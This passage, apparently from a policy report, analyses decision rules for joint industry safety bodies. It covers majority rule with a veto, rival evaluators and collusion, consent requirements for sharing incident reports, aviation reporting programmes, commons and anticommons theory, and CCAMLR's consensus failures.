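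*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, both in groups whose members had common interests and in groups whose members' interests conflicted. Without discussion, outcomes differed significantly between the three rules, in the directions theory predicts. When subjects could talk, the differences shrank considerably and decisions improved under every rule.

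This is good evidence that the strategic voting problem matters less when people can talk freely. It is weaker evidence about rival firms, whose employees may need a lawyer's approval before they describe a test result. An evaluator who explains how she found a flaw may also reveal her employer's methods, whereas laboratory subjects risk almost nothing by talking.

### A majority rule with a veto

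A body can let every member block a decision and still make good use of weak evidence. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, propose giving members three options, "yes", "no" and "veto". A proposal passes if enough members (for example, a majority) vote yes and nobody vetoes it. Under unanimity, every "no" is a veto, so a member with a mild doubt must either suppress it or block the proposal alone.

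In their opening example, each of three members has evidence that is right two-thirds of the time, and the group decides either by unanimity or by majority rule with a veto. Some members may oppose the proposal whatever the evidence, and they will veto it under either rule. The rules can therefore give different results only when no such member is present, so the others can vote as if there were none. In that case, unanimity leads to the correct decision about 65% of the time. Majority rule with a veto does so 74% of the time, which is the most that three such pieces of evidence allow.

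Bouton and colleagues prove that, when members who care about the evidence weigh the two errors alike, no member loses by switching from unanimity to a majority rule with a veto. This holds even for a member that already knows its own evidence and interests. In practice, the gain would disappear if members kept voting as they did under unanimity, which is also an equilibrium of the new rule. Bouton and colleagues consider this unlikely, and their laboratory experiments largely support them.

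Replacing unanimity with strict consensus would not bring the same gain. Bouton and colleagues show that objecting under consensus is strategically equivalent to voting no under unanimity, and staying silent is equivalent to voting yes, so members still have only two options.

The United Nations Security Council works much like the proposed rule. A resolution needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The UN Charter requires the permanent members' concurring votes, but in practice the Council does not treat a voluntary abstention as a veto, so a permanent member can withhold its support without blocking the resolution. Of the 1,068 resolutions that the Council adopted between 1946 and 1997, 300 passed without the explicit support of all five, and in December 1973 one passed with all five abstaining. Members therefore do use this middle option, but these figures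 don't measure whether the resulting decisions were wise.

On a testing panel, the third option would let evaluators distinguish a worrying result from a decisive one. Suppose an evaluator testing an unsafe product has a 30% chance of finding a decisive flaw, a 50% chance of a worrying result and a 20% chance of a clean one. A safe product gives a worrying result 20% of the time and a clean one otherwise. The panel clears a product if at least three of the five evaluators vote "safe" and nobody vetoes it, and an evaluator vetoes only over a decisive flaw. If evaluators vote honestly, the panel releases 2.4% of unsafe products, compared with 5.8% under a plain majority rule, and it blocks no more safe products than majority rule does.

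Which decision evaluators can veto matters as much as which decision requires unanimity. If a product is released by default and evaluators can veto a decision to block it, the same design protects the developer instead of the public. The design's advantage over unanimity also shrinks if evaluators want the same things and can talk freely, because they can then pool their evidence.

### Evaluators who compete with the firm under test

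In Bouton and colleagues' model, a member that vetoes for private reasons is protecting an interest the body has agreed to respect, which is not true of a rival that vetoes a competitor's product to keep it off the market.

Suppose some of the five evaluators work for rivals and say "unsafe" whatever they find, while the rest are honest and right 80% of the time. If a product needs all five votes to clear, one rival's evaluator can block every product. Majority rule works better when there is only one such evaluator, but three can still block every product.

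| Rivals on a panel of five, majority rule | Share of unsafe products it blocks | Share of safe products it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 6% |
| 1 | 97% | 18% |
| 2 | 99% | 49% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

Evaluators can also be biased toward calling a product safe. A developer may judge a competitor's product leniently if it expects that competitor to test the developer's next product. On a panel of five, one evaluator who always votes "safe" lowers the share of unsafe products that a majority catches from 94% to 82%. If blocking a product requires all five votes, that evaluator prevents any product from being blocked.

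The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, in which the evaluator steps aside. If one rival among the five does so and the body still requires three "unsafe" votes, the remaining four block 82% of unsafe products and 3% of safe ones. If the body lowers the requirement to two votes, they block 97% of unsafe products and 18% of safe ones. These rates are the same as when the rival takes part, because the rival's "unsafe" vote is in effect guaranteed and only two more are needed. A charter that provides for recusal should therefore also specify how many votes are required after one.

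Recusal doesn't help when every evaluator has a conflict of interest. If a body consists of six competing developers and one submits a product, the other five are all rivals. When two developers test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, each developer's only evaluator is a competitor.

A joint body can reduce a rival's influence without excluding the rival by requiring evaluators to publish their tests and logs. Others can then try to reproduce a claimed failure, and the body can allow a veto only if someone else succeeds. If publishing a result would show outsiders how to attack the product, the evaluator can share it with the panel alone.

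A rival can still mislead by running many tests and publishing only the failures. If it runs 20 independent tests on a safe product, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one failure. Fixing the tests in advance and publishing all the results would make this much harder. Repeating a failed test would also help, unless the false alarm comes from a flaw in the test itself.

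If rivals may have coordinated their votes, a unanimous verdict can be weaker evidence than a divided one. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan uses this idea to explain a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a unanimous vote to convict in a capital case acquitted the accused. In Dewan's model, a captured court always convicts unanimously, whatever the evidence, so even one dissent shows that the court was not captured.

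In the five-evaluator example, a four-to-one vote for "unsafe" puts the odds of danger at 64 to 1 if the evaluators are independent. A unanimous vote would put them at 1,024 to 1, but if there is a 5% chance that all five have agreed to block the product whatever they find, the odds fall to about 7 to 1. A unanimous vote is weaker evidence of danger than a four-to-one vote once the chance of collusion exceeds about 0.5%. A safety body could send unanimous verdicts from a panel of rivals to an outside reviewer, but it should not release a product because everyone called it dangerous. Colluding firms could avoid the review by having one of them vote "safe", which would probably be easier for them than for someone trying to capture a court.

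Outside evaluators have no competing product, but they may know less about the technology. Suppose five outsiders vote by majority and each is right 70% of the time. Their panel blocks 84% of unsafe products and 16% of safe ones. If both kinds of product are equally common, the panel is right 84% of the time, compared with 90% for a panel of better-informed insiders that includes one rival and 75% for one that includes two. In this example, replacing insiders with outsiders is worthwhile only if at least two of the insiders would vote for commercial reasons.

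An outside auditor who votes "unsafe" may also lose the developer as a client, even if the panel clears the product. Under majority rule, she may hope that enough others will vote to block so that she doesn't have to. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* finds that unanimity can reduce this kind of free-riding, because each member's vote matters more often. On a testing panel, this favours a rule that all must agree to block. If all must agree to clear, one "unsafe" vote is enough to block the product, and each auditor can wait for another to cast it. A secret ballot would reduce the risk of losing a client under any rule, and the panel could still publish the test results without naming the auditors who voted.

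## Sharing incident reports when consent is required

A testing panel can pool only the evidence its members provide. Firms can withhold incident reports more easily than test results, because often nobody outside the firm knows an incident occurred. Even when a firm is willing to share a report, a charter may let other firms block it before it reaches anyone who could use it.

### Three consents

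Suppose an attacker breaks into firm A through a flaw in software that firm B sells and several other members use. The joint body receives a report only if firm A agrees to submit one. Firm A may also have to agree to onward release, in which the body passes the report to other members or outsiders. The charter may require consent from every other firm the report names or affects, which here means firm B and all its customers in the body.

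A firm may be happy to submit a report but refuse to let it be passed on, and a body that releases the report without permission can lose all of that firm's later ones. In January 2003 Next Generation Software Services, a security company, accused CERT, a government-sponsored centre that collects reports of software flaws, of passing its findings to third parties. The company believed that potential competitors had received them. It then cut its ties with CERT, according to *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005).

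The third consent protects firms that did not write the report. Firm B may need a few weeks to repair the flaw before attackers learn of it, or it may find that firm A has described the flaw wrongly. These are good reasons for a short delay and a right of reply, but not for letting firm B block the report. If every affected firm must agree, a report about a flaw that all members share needs unanimous consent.

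The table shows how many reports get through if each firm agrees with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance that each firm agrees | Reporter alone decides | Reporter and one named firm | All six members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 64% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 53% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

A report that worries one firm's lawyers will often worry another's, so real firms don't decide independently. If all six always reached the same decision, 90% of reports in the second row would pass, so the true figure probably lies between 53% and 90%.

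The reports that are released are also likely to be the less useful ones. Suppose half of all reports describe mild incidents, which each firm agrees to release 98% of the time, and half describe serious incidents, which each firm agrees to release only 80% of the time. If six firms must consent, 89% of the mild reports are released and 26% of the serious ones. Serious incidents then make up only 23% of the reports members read, and a member that judged the industry by those reports would think it much safer than it is.

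Some reports may be blocked only because a firm is slow to reply. If each of six firms objects to 4% of reports and does not respond to another 6%, 53% of reports are released when all six must consent explicitly, and 78% when silence counts as consent after a deadline.

### A sharing game with six firms

Dropping the third consent does not make firms willing to report. Suppose each of six firms holds one report that is worth 2 units to each of the other five. A firm that discloses its report loses 5 units through embarrassment, legal risk and staff time. If all six share, each gains 10 units from the others' reports and loses 5 by disclosing its own, for a net gain of 5.

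| What happens | Everyone can read the reports | Only contributors can read them |
|---|---|---|
| All six share | Each gains 5 | Each gains 5 |
| One firm withholds | It gains 10, the others 3 each | It gains 0, the others 3 each |
| Nobody shares | Each gains 0 | Each gains 0 |

If everyone can read the reports, a firm is 5 units better off withholding its own, whatever the others do, so nobody shares. If only contributors can read them, a firm that withholds while the others share is 5 units worse off than if it had shared too.

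The six firms could also solve the problem with a vote, by agreeing that nobody has to share unless all of them do, but one unusual member could block sharing for everyone. If a firm would lose 12 units by disclosing its reports, full sharing would leave it 2 units worse off, so it would use its veto and no firm would gain anything. When access depends on contributing, each firm decides only for itself. That firm would stay out, and the other five could still trade reports and gain 3 units each.

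Vives (1990), in *Trade Association Disclosure Rules, Incentives to Share Information, and Welfare*, reaches a similar result for market data. In a model where no single firm is large enough to move the market, firms have an incentive to share only if the association excludes non-contributors from the pool. But *The Perils of Sharing Information in a Trade Association under a Strategic Wholesale Price* models retailers that buy from one manufacturer, and finds that when the wholesale price is fixed from outside, they have an incentive to share forecasts whether or not non-contributors are excluded.

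A contributors-only pool can still fail to start. A firm that expects nobody else to share would lose 5 units by contributing and gain nothing. With two other contributors, it would gain 4 units and lose 5, so it would still stay out. It would need three other contributors to come out ahead, gaining 6 units and losing 5. The body therefore needs four firms to commit together, which it can arrange with the kind of minimum participation clause that founders use.

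Exclusion also keeps warnings from a firm that may have the next accident, and the whole industry may suffer as a result. The body could send urgent warnings to every firm and reserve the detailed analysis for contributors. In the example, firms still gain from sharing as long as outsiders get less than half of the reports' value.

### When nobody can check a report

A contributors-only rule fails if a firm can get access by filing an empty or misleading report. A firm that loses nothing by filing such a report gains 10 from reading the others' reports, the same as if access were open.

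Amir Ziv showed in 1993 that rivals may well misreport the information they share. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) summarises his model, in which firms exchange figures on their production costs and then decide how much to produce. Sharing would be valuable if every firm told the truth, but each has an incentive to understate its costs, because rivals that expect a strong competitor will produce less and leave it more of the market. Earlier models had mostly assumed that firms report truthfully or that a trade association can audit them.

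Ziv's remedy is to charge a firm more when it reports a lower cost, so that it has to pay to look strong. The firms can pay these charges to each other, which lowers the overall expense. A safety body could similarly charge a firm more for reporting no incidents than for admitting one. This would make concealment more expensive, but a firm that really had no incidents would also pay the higher charge.

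Audits deter empty reports more directly. Suppose the body detects an empty report with probability *p* and then denies its author access. Filing one is worth 10(1 − *p*), compared with 5 for an honest report, so the body must catch at least half of them. If it also fines the author 10 units, catching a quarter is enough.

An auditor can confirm a reported incident more easily than find one that a firm left out. If a firm would lose 1 unit by disclosing a mild incident and 8 by disclosing a serious one, it can meet a requirement of one report by sending only the mild one. If the body requires a report every year, an honest firm may have no incident to report. It's better to make access depend on something the body can observe continuously, such as automatic logs or an auditor's right to inspect a firm's internal incident register.

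### What rivals do with the information

The sharing game assumes a 5-unit cost of disclosure. Part of that cost depends on how rivals respond to what they learn. Economists have studied these responses since the early 1980s, mostly when the shared information is about markets.

*Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Gal-Or, 1985) models firms that each receive their own imperfect estimate of demand, decide how much of it to reveal, and then choose how much to produce. In the only equilibrium, no firm shares anything, however closely the estimates agree. *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing* (Li, 1985) finds the same for facts that affect all firms alike, but finds that every firm fully reveals facts specific to itself, such as its own costs.

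Rivals' reactions explain the difference. When a firm tells its competitors that demand will be high, they expand too and push the price down. When it tells them that its own costs are low, they expect it to produce more, so they produce less. The firms commit to a policy before they know whether their news will be good or bad, so their choice depends on the average effect. According to Currarini and Feri's survey, *Information sharing in oligopoly*, sharing information about demand is also profitable if firms compete by setting prices, because a rival that learns of high demand raises its price.

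Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, let only contributors see the pooled estimate of demand, and assumed that production costs rise steeply. In this model, producing *x* units costs *dx*², and the price falls by *b* for every extra unit that the industry sells. With *n* firms, pooling raises every firm's expected profit, however accurate its own estimate, if

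*d* ≥ *b*(*n* − 1)/2

*d* must be at least half of *b* for two firms and 2.5 times *b* for six. When costs rise this steeply, producing the wrong amount is expensive, so a firm gains more from a better forecast than it loses by giving up its advantage over rivals. Currarini and Feri note that selling sufficiently different products has the same effect.

Whenever pooling is profitable in Kirby's model, no firm wants to leave a pool that all the others have joined. But sharing nothing is also an equilibrium, as in the six-firm game. Kirby assumes truthful reports, partly because a single firm can do little to distort an average. That reason doesn't apply to incident reports, since one false account of a serious accident can lead every reader to look for the wrong fault.

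Kirby also surveyed 64 trade associations. Of these, 24 exchanged information, and only 8 of those limited the results to participants. Most exchanges therefore worked without this restriction, which is recommended in theory. However, some associations sold their figures to any firm, so non-contributors sometimes had to pay for them.

### Security breaches

Reports of security breaches resemble safety incident reports more closely than demand forecasts do. Gordon and colleagues model two firms that spend money to prevent breaches and can share part of what they learn. They deliberately leave out the obvious reasons for secrecy by assuming that disclosure costs nothing and that a firm doesn't profit from its rival's breaches. Each firm still prefers to withhold what it learns.

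In a simple version, what one firm shares replaces some of the other's own spending. Suppose each firm would spend 12 units alone, and each shares half of what it learns. Each then spends 8 units and gets the equivalent of another 4 from its partner, so both have the same protection as before for two-thirds of the cost.

If firm 1 stops sharing while firm 2 continues, firm 2 loses firm 1's help and goes back to spending 12. Half of that spills over to firm 1, which can cut its own spending to 6. Firm 1 saves 2 units by making firm 2 spend more. Firm 2 has the same incentive, and once both stop sharing, each spends 12 again. If firms can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium in the model is for both to share nothing.

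Enforced sharing always lowers the firms' total costs in this model, but it can make them less secure. In one of Gordon and colleagues' numerical examples, a firm responds to its partner's information by cutting its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises by about 4%. The firm is better off because it saves more than it loses, but its customers may not be, since the model counts only the firms' losses.

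Gordon and colleagues propose charging each member for the other members' actual losses, minus the losses expected under the best possible arrangement. Each firm would then care about its partner's breaches as much as its own, and in equilibrium the charges would balance out on average. But the body would have to verify every loss and know how each firm's spending affects its risk. In a body of six, a breach that cost one member 100 units would also add 100 units to the charge for each of the other five, which few firms would agree to.

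There is little evidence on how often companies shared incident reports in the early 2000s. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which 48% of respondents said that their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% notified an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), an industry body set up to receive such reports. The survey doesn't show how often ISAC members withheld reports, because many respondents may not have belonged to one.

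### When competition helps

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful conclusion by adding customers to the model. Two firms choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set prices. If a firm shares details of its breaches, the details may leak and drive away its customers. But customers gain confidence in the rival that receives the information, so demand for the rival's product rises and it can charge more, which reduces the pressure on the first firm to cut its own price.

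A firm gains more from its rival's higher price when the two compete more closely. As a simple case, suppose that sharing a fraction *s* of its information raises demand for the rival's product by *s* units, while leaks lower demand for the firm's own product by *s*². Let *c* be the sales a firm gains when its rival raises prices by one unit, divided by the sales it loses when it raises its own price by one unit. A firm acting alone then shares *c*/4 of its information, which is 10% if *c* is 0.4 and 20% if *c* is 0.8. A joint body that chose *s* to maximise the two firms' combined profits would have each share 50%.

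In the full model, too, such a body chooses more sharing than the firms would choose separately, but less than would be best for society, because it ignores the benefit to consumers. Larger firms share more, and a firm that publicly commits to sharing can lead a rival to do the same. These results favour letting a large member go first instead of waiting for everyone to agree.

These results depend on shared information increasing demand for the rival's product. If it reduces that demand, neither firm shares anything. A report that makes customers distrust a whole technology could reduce demand in this way. Sharing also becomes less attractive if it lowers the rival's cost of serving each additional customer, because the rival can then cut its prices.

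Competition encourages a company to share incident reports when making a rival safer would attract new customers to the whole industry or lead the rival to charge more. It discourages sharing when the rival could use the information to take the company's customers or produce more cheaply. For example, an AI developer might gladly explain how an attacker impersonated its staff but refuse to explain a training failure if the solution would save a competitor months of work.

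In these models, part of the gain from sharing comes from higher prices. Gal-Or and Ghose warn that a joint body that let its members coordinate prices would leave society worse off. This risk is one reason competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Firms that share incident reports need a way to state who may receive them. The usual method in computer security is the Traffic Light Protocol, maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. Version 2.0 has been current since August 2022, according to *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a guide from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. The source of the information attaches one of four labels, and the amber label has a stricter variant.

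| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it, such as those present at a meeting |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| Clear | Anyone |

FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* requires recipients to get the source's explicit permission before sharing information more widely than its label allows. The source can also add restrictions. Under this system of originator control, the firm that supplied the information decides who can receive it, without a vote by the other members.

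The label gives consent to onward release in advance, which saves time. If firm A reports a break-in under an amber label, firm C can tell its engineers and warn clients who need to protect themselves, without asking A or waiting for a committee. Under a red label, firm C's representative at the meeting could not tell the engineers who would have to fix the problem. FIRST reserves red for information that recipients cannot act on without significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of those involved, but the source decides whether a report meets that test.

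The protocol does not provide for the third consent. If firm A's report names firm B, A alone chooses the label, and B can only ask for a narrower one. The protocol also sets no penalty for recipients that break its rules. FIRST states that the protocol is not a formal classification scheme and makes the source responsible for ensuring that recipients understand and can follow it. The protocol works best among people who expect to need each other's information again. A joint safety body that wants legal protection would have to add a contract.

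### How US aviation removed most of the vetoes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began to collect the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts read them, sometimes call the reporter for more information, and remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public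 database. They return the part of the form that identifies the reporter as proof of submission. Reports of accidents and crimes do not get this protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities.

Federal regulations bar the FAA from using a protected report to punish the person who sent it. The FAA also waives the penalty for a violation it discovers another way, if the reporter filed within ten days and had not broken the rules in the previous five years. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved an accident, a crime or a lack of competence. The FAA can still record the violation.

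In the six-firm game, this protection works like a reward for reporting. If immunity adds 6 units to a pilot's payoff and filing subtracts 5, the pilot gains 1 by reporting, regardless of who else contributes or reads the reports. NASA can therefore open its database to everyone without destroying the incentive to report. The pilot also doesn't need permission from the airline, which might otherwise keep the report secret to avoid embarrassment. When a joint body accepts reports only from firms, employees can't report to it themselves if their employer is reluctant.

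Participation is high. NASA received roughly 100,000 reports a year before the pandemic, and it says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. But the number of reports doesn't measure the number of accidents prevented. It also doesn't show how often an event happens, since people choose what to report and immunity gives them a special reason to report possible violations.

### Pooling the airlines' own data

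Airlines also hold flight-recorder data and confidential reports from their staff, which they would not put in a public database. Since 2007 many have contributed such data to the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, operates the programme for the FAA and the industry, and an executive board with members from both approves its studies. The rules allow the use of airlines' data only to improve safety, and forbid using it to punish an airline or its staff or to rank airlines. An airline can compare its figures with an industry average but can't see a named competitor's.

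An airline consents to these terms when it joins, and the board decides on particular studies, so the programme doesn't need a separate agreement from every airline whose flights appear in the data. By the early 2020s, the programme's members operated nearly all US airline flights.

The confidentiality rules that persuaded airlines to contribute also kept useful findings from the FAA inspectors who supervised them. A 2013 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the programme showed promise but that inspectors had only limited access to its information.

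The Commercial Aviation Safety Team decides how to act on such findings. Government and industry founded it in the late 1990s, and its members include the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions. They study accidents and emerging risks, estimate how much each possible remedy would help, and choose remedies by consensus, which members then carry out voluntarily. Pilots can send reports to NASA, and NASA can release them, without the team's consensus.

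The team's best-known result is an 83% fall in the risk of death on US commercial flights between 1998 and 2008. The FAA, which is a member, attributes the fall to the team's work, new aircraft, regulations and other activities. One of the team's first remedies was equipment that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. The FAA made it compulsory for airliners in 2000, so part of the improvement came from a legal requirement. Fatal crashes are so rare that one or two can change the rate sharply, and nobody can observe how safe US flights would have been under a different decision rule.

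A later accident shows that pooling information doesn't ensure anyone acts on it. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. In its preliminary report, the National Transportation Safety Board counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near that airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The authorities already had the data behind these figures, but the helicopter route stayed open until the collision.

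## What commons governance says about who should decide

Airlines that pool their flight data also share the public's trust in flying. Reading an incident report doesn't use it up, but one crash can deplete that trust and drive customers away from every airline. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling notes that in the 1950s, when there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year, only 20% of Americans were willing to fly. It also blames the public reaction to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant for keeping the US nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades.

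Economists call a resource a commons if it is hard to keep people from using it and each use leaves less for everyone else. Fisheries and shared pastures are the standard examples. An industry's reputation fits this definition fairly well, because a firm that skimps on testing keeps the savings and puts every firm's reputation at risk. But skimping on testing is harder to detect than overfishing, because a fishing community can count its catch, while a firm can skimp for years before an accident reveals it.

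Reading incident reports doesn't use them up, so a pool of them is not a commons in this sense. The pool fails if too few firms contribute, or if so many firms can refuse permission that nobody can use the reports. A veto can therefore harm both the pool and the industry's reputation, because one firm can block the release of a report that others need, or block limits that would protect that reputation.

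### Who acts for the group

Mancur Olson, an American economist, explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why groups often fail to act on an interest that all their members share. Suppose yearly inspections of an industry cost 3 units and prevent 5 units of damage to its reputation. With five equal firms, each gains 1 unit, so no firm will pay for the inspections by itself. If one firm has 70% of the market and gains 3.5 units, it will pay the full cost, and the small firms will benefit for free. With 50 equal firms, each gains only 0.1 units. Olson expected large groups to need either compulsion or a reward that only contributors receive. Access to a pool of incident reports could be such a reward.

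On this theory, a joint safety body may depend on its largest member for money and staff. If every small firm also had a veto, each could demand concessions before letting the large firm pay for inspections that benefit them all.

Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, studied communities that had long managed shared resources, such as forests and fisheries, successfully. Until the 1980s, many scholars had assumed that the people who share such resources could not manage them themselves, and recommended government control or private ownership. Ostrom found that the communities' rules differed widely, but in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she proposed eight principles that the lasting arrangements seemed to share.

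Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the principles on 77 cases. They split three of the eight principles in two. For each case, they recorded whether each principle held and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. The table shows success rates calculated from their counts. The totals vary because many case descriptions lacked information on some principles.

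| Principle | Successes where it held | Successes where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear limits of the resource itself | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most people affected can take part in changing the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
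| Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties that grow with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Outside authorities respect the right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Several layers of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

### Taking part without a veto

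Ostrom's principle on changing the rules is that people affected by them can take part in changing them, not that everyone must agree. A body can satisfy it by hearing all its members and then deciding by majority. Workers, customers and neighbours are also affected, and if they have no seat, the body can fail the principle even when it requires unanimity among firms. The usual argument for participation is that users know local conditions better than outsiders do, and members can contribute that knowledge without having a veto.

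Some critics worry that powerful people can capture a participatory process that looks sound on paper. The first API committee on worker fatigue had this weakness because industry could outvote the union. Yoon (2000), in *Majoritarian Management of the Commons and Anti-Commons*, points out that majority rule can also destroy the whole value of a commons if separate majorities can each authorise its use. In a safety body, one majority might exempt its own members' products from testing, and a different majority might then exempt others.

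The case for monitors who answer to the users looks especially strong, with 27 successes in 28 cases. In one forest in Nepal, households hired, paid and supervised two guards. In another, the local authorities paid the guards, users had no say over them, and people began to cut too much timber. Villagers who depend on a forest suffer if its guards are lax, but much of the harm from an unsafe product may fall on people outside the industry, so inspectors who answer only to the firms may be more lenient than the public would want.

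The counts also don't prove that monitoring causes success. One Indian study that Cox and colleagues reviewed found that forests were in better condition where villages employed a guard for more months of the year. Another, covering 95 forest systems, found that guards were more common where forests were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired them in response to the damage.

Penalties that start small let a community correct a first offence without driving the offender away. Three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra had such penalties on paper, but only the one that strictly enforced them managed its forest well. In a district of Zimbabwe, however, villagers preferred to spend time negotiating a consensus over water rather than impose sanctions, and they cooperated well. They also shared family ties, churches and savings clubs, which rival companies mostly lack.

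Layers of organisation reduce the number of decisions that need everyone's agreement. For example, a small technical group could send out urgent warnings, while the full membership decided on changes to the charter. This principle had the weakest evidence of the eight, falling just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the cases and counted a case as a success only if the resource had not deteriorated and the users had avoided serious conflict. With the split principles counted separately, successful cases averaged 8.7 of the 11 and unsuccessful ones 4.3. Every case with at least ten principles succeeded. They concluded that little can be learned from a single principle and that success depends on combinations, though they had complete information on only 27 of the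 cases.

Giving firms a say in the rules is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself. Evidence from villages also may not apply well to large companies. Cox and colleagues did not study larger systems, although they thought it plausible that participation, proportional benefits, dispute settlement and layered organisation would help there too.

### When too many people can refuse

Ostrom's cases mostly concern people who might take too much from a resource. The opposite problem is an anticommons, in which many people can each keep others out and the resource goes to waste. The law professor Michael Heller introduced the idea in a 1998 article, *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*. He had noticed that many buildings in Moscow stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks in the street outside. Anyone who wanted to use a building needed permission from several agencies, and any one of them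 could refuse.

Buchanan and Yoon (2000) modeled the idea mathematically in *Symmetric Tragedies*. Suppose 42 researchers would use a body of test data if it were free, and each extra unit of price deters one of them. Six firms each own part of the data, and a researcher needs permission from all six. Each firm sets its own fee.

If the other five tolls add up to *T*, a firm that charges *p* attracts 42 − *T* − *p* researchers and earns *p*(42 − *T* − *p*). It earns the most when *p* = (42 − *T*)/2. If all six firms set their tolls this way, *T* = 5*p*, so each charges 6. The total price is 36, and only six researchers use the data.

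| Firms that each set a toll | Each firm's toll | Total price | Researchers who use the data | Combined revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 441 |
| 2 | 14 | 28 | 14 | 392 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 6 | 216 |

With *n* owners, use falls to 1/(*n* + 1) of what it would be if the data were free, which is half with one owner and a seventh with six. A firm that raises its toll drives away researchers who would also have paid the other five firms, and it ignores those firms' loss. The owners are worse off too, since each would earn 73.5 instead of 36 if the six set one joint price of 21 and split the revenue.

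Buchanan and Yoon use the example of a car park, where each extra car makes parking less convenient for the rest. A single owner makes the best use of it by halving the number of cars. If demand follows a straight line, six users who cannot keep each other out would waste exactly as much of its value through crowding as six owners would through high tolls.

Extra readers do not use up reports or test data, so even a single toll wastes some of their value. In the example, free access would be worth 882 units to the researchers, but with six tolls, researchers and owners together get only 234. A joint safety body that treats its reports like a scarce pasture may therefore restrict access unnecessarily. It may still need to restrict access for other reasons, such as to keep out attackers or firms that contribute nothing.

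Firms with a veto may want something other than money in return for their consent. One might demand a delay before release, another the removal of technical details, and a third the right to approve any publication. Each condition may be tolerable, but a report that must meet six of them may arrive too late or omit the part that matters. The firms could solve this problem by agreeing on one set of terms in advance. But Buchanan and Yoon warn that some people with a right to refuse are not holding out for better terms. An official may gain nothing personally from granting a permit, and a "genuine zealot" may turn down any compensation.

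### Consensus in the Antarctic

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages fishing in the Southern Ocean. Its members, now 26 countries and the European Union, decide by consensus. In 2009 they committed to creating a network of marine protected areas, where they would restrict or ban fishing. In late 2014, campaigners quoted by Taipei Times (2014) described four years of failed attempts and blamed China and Russia for blocking the latest proposals.

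Two years later, all the members, including the two countries that had resisted, agreed to protect a large area in the Ross Sea for 35 years. Agreement was possible under consensus, but the members have adopted no protected area since.

Krill fishing shows how much depends on what happens when members fail to agree. Since 1991, CCAMLR has limited the catch of krill, small crustaceans that penguins, seals and whales eat, to 620,000 tonnes a year in the Atlantic part of the Southern Ocean until members agree on new rules. In 2009 it added a measure, CM 51-07, that spread this catch across several areas so that boats would not take too much from one place. Unlike the overall limit, CM 51-07 would lapse unless renewed. Members renewed it in 2021, even though talks on protected areas failed for the fifth year in a row, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Efforts to Expand Southern Ocean Protections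 Stall at CCAMLR* (2021).

In July 2024, members met in South Korea to combine new krill limits with a protected area near the Antarctic Peninsula. *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty* (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, 2024) reports that many delegates left believing the main countries had reached an understanding. At the annual meeting that autumn, the package failed, and China and Russia blocked the renewal of CM 51-07. Without that measure, boats could take the entire 620,000-tonne krill limit from a single area.

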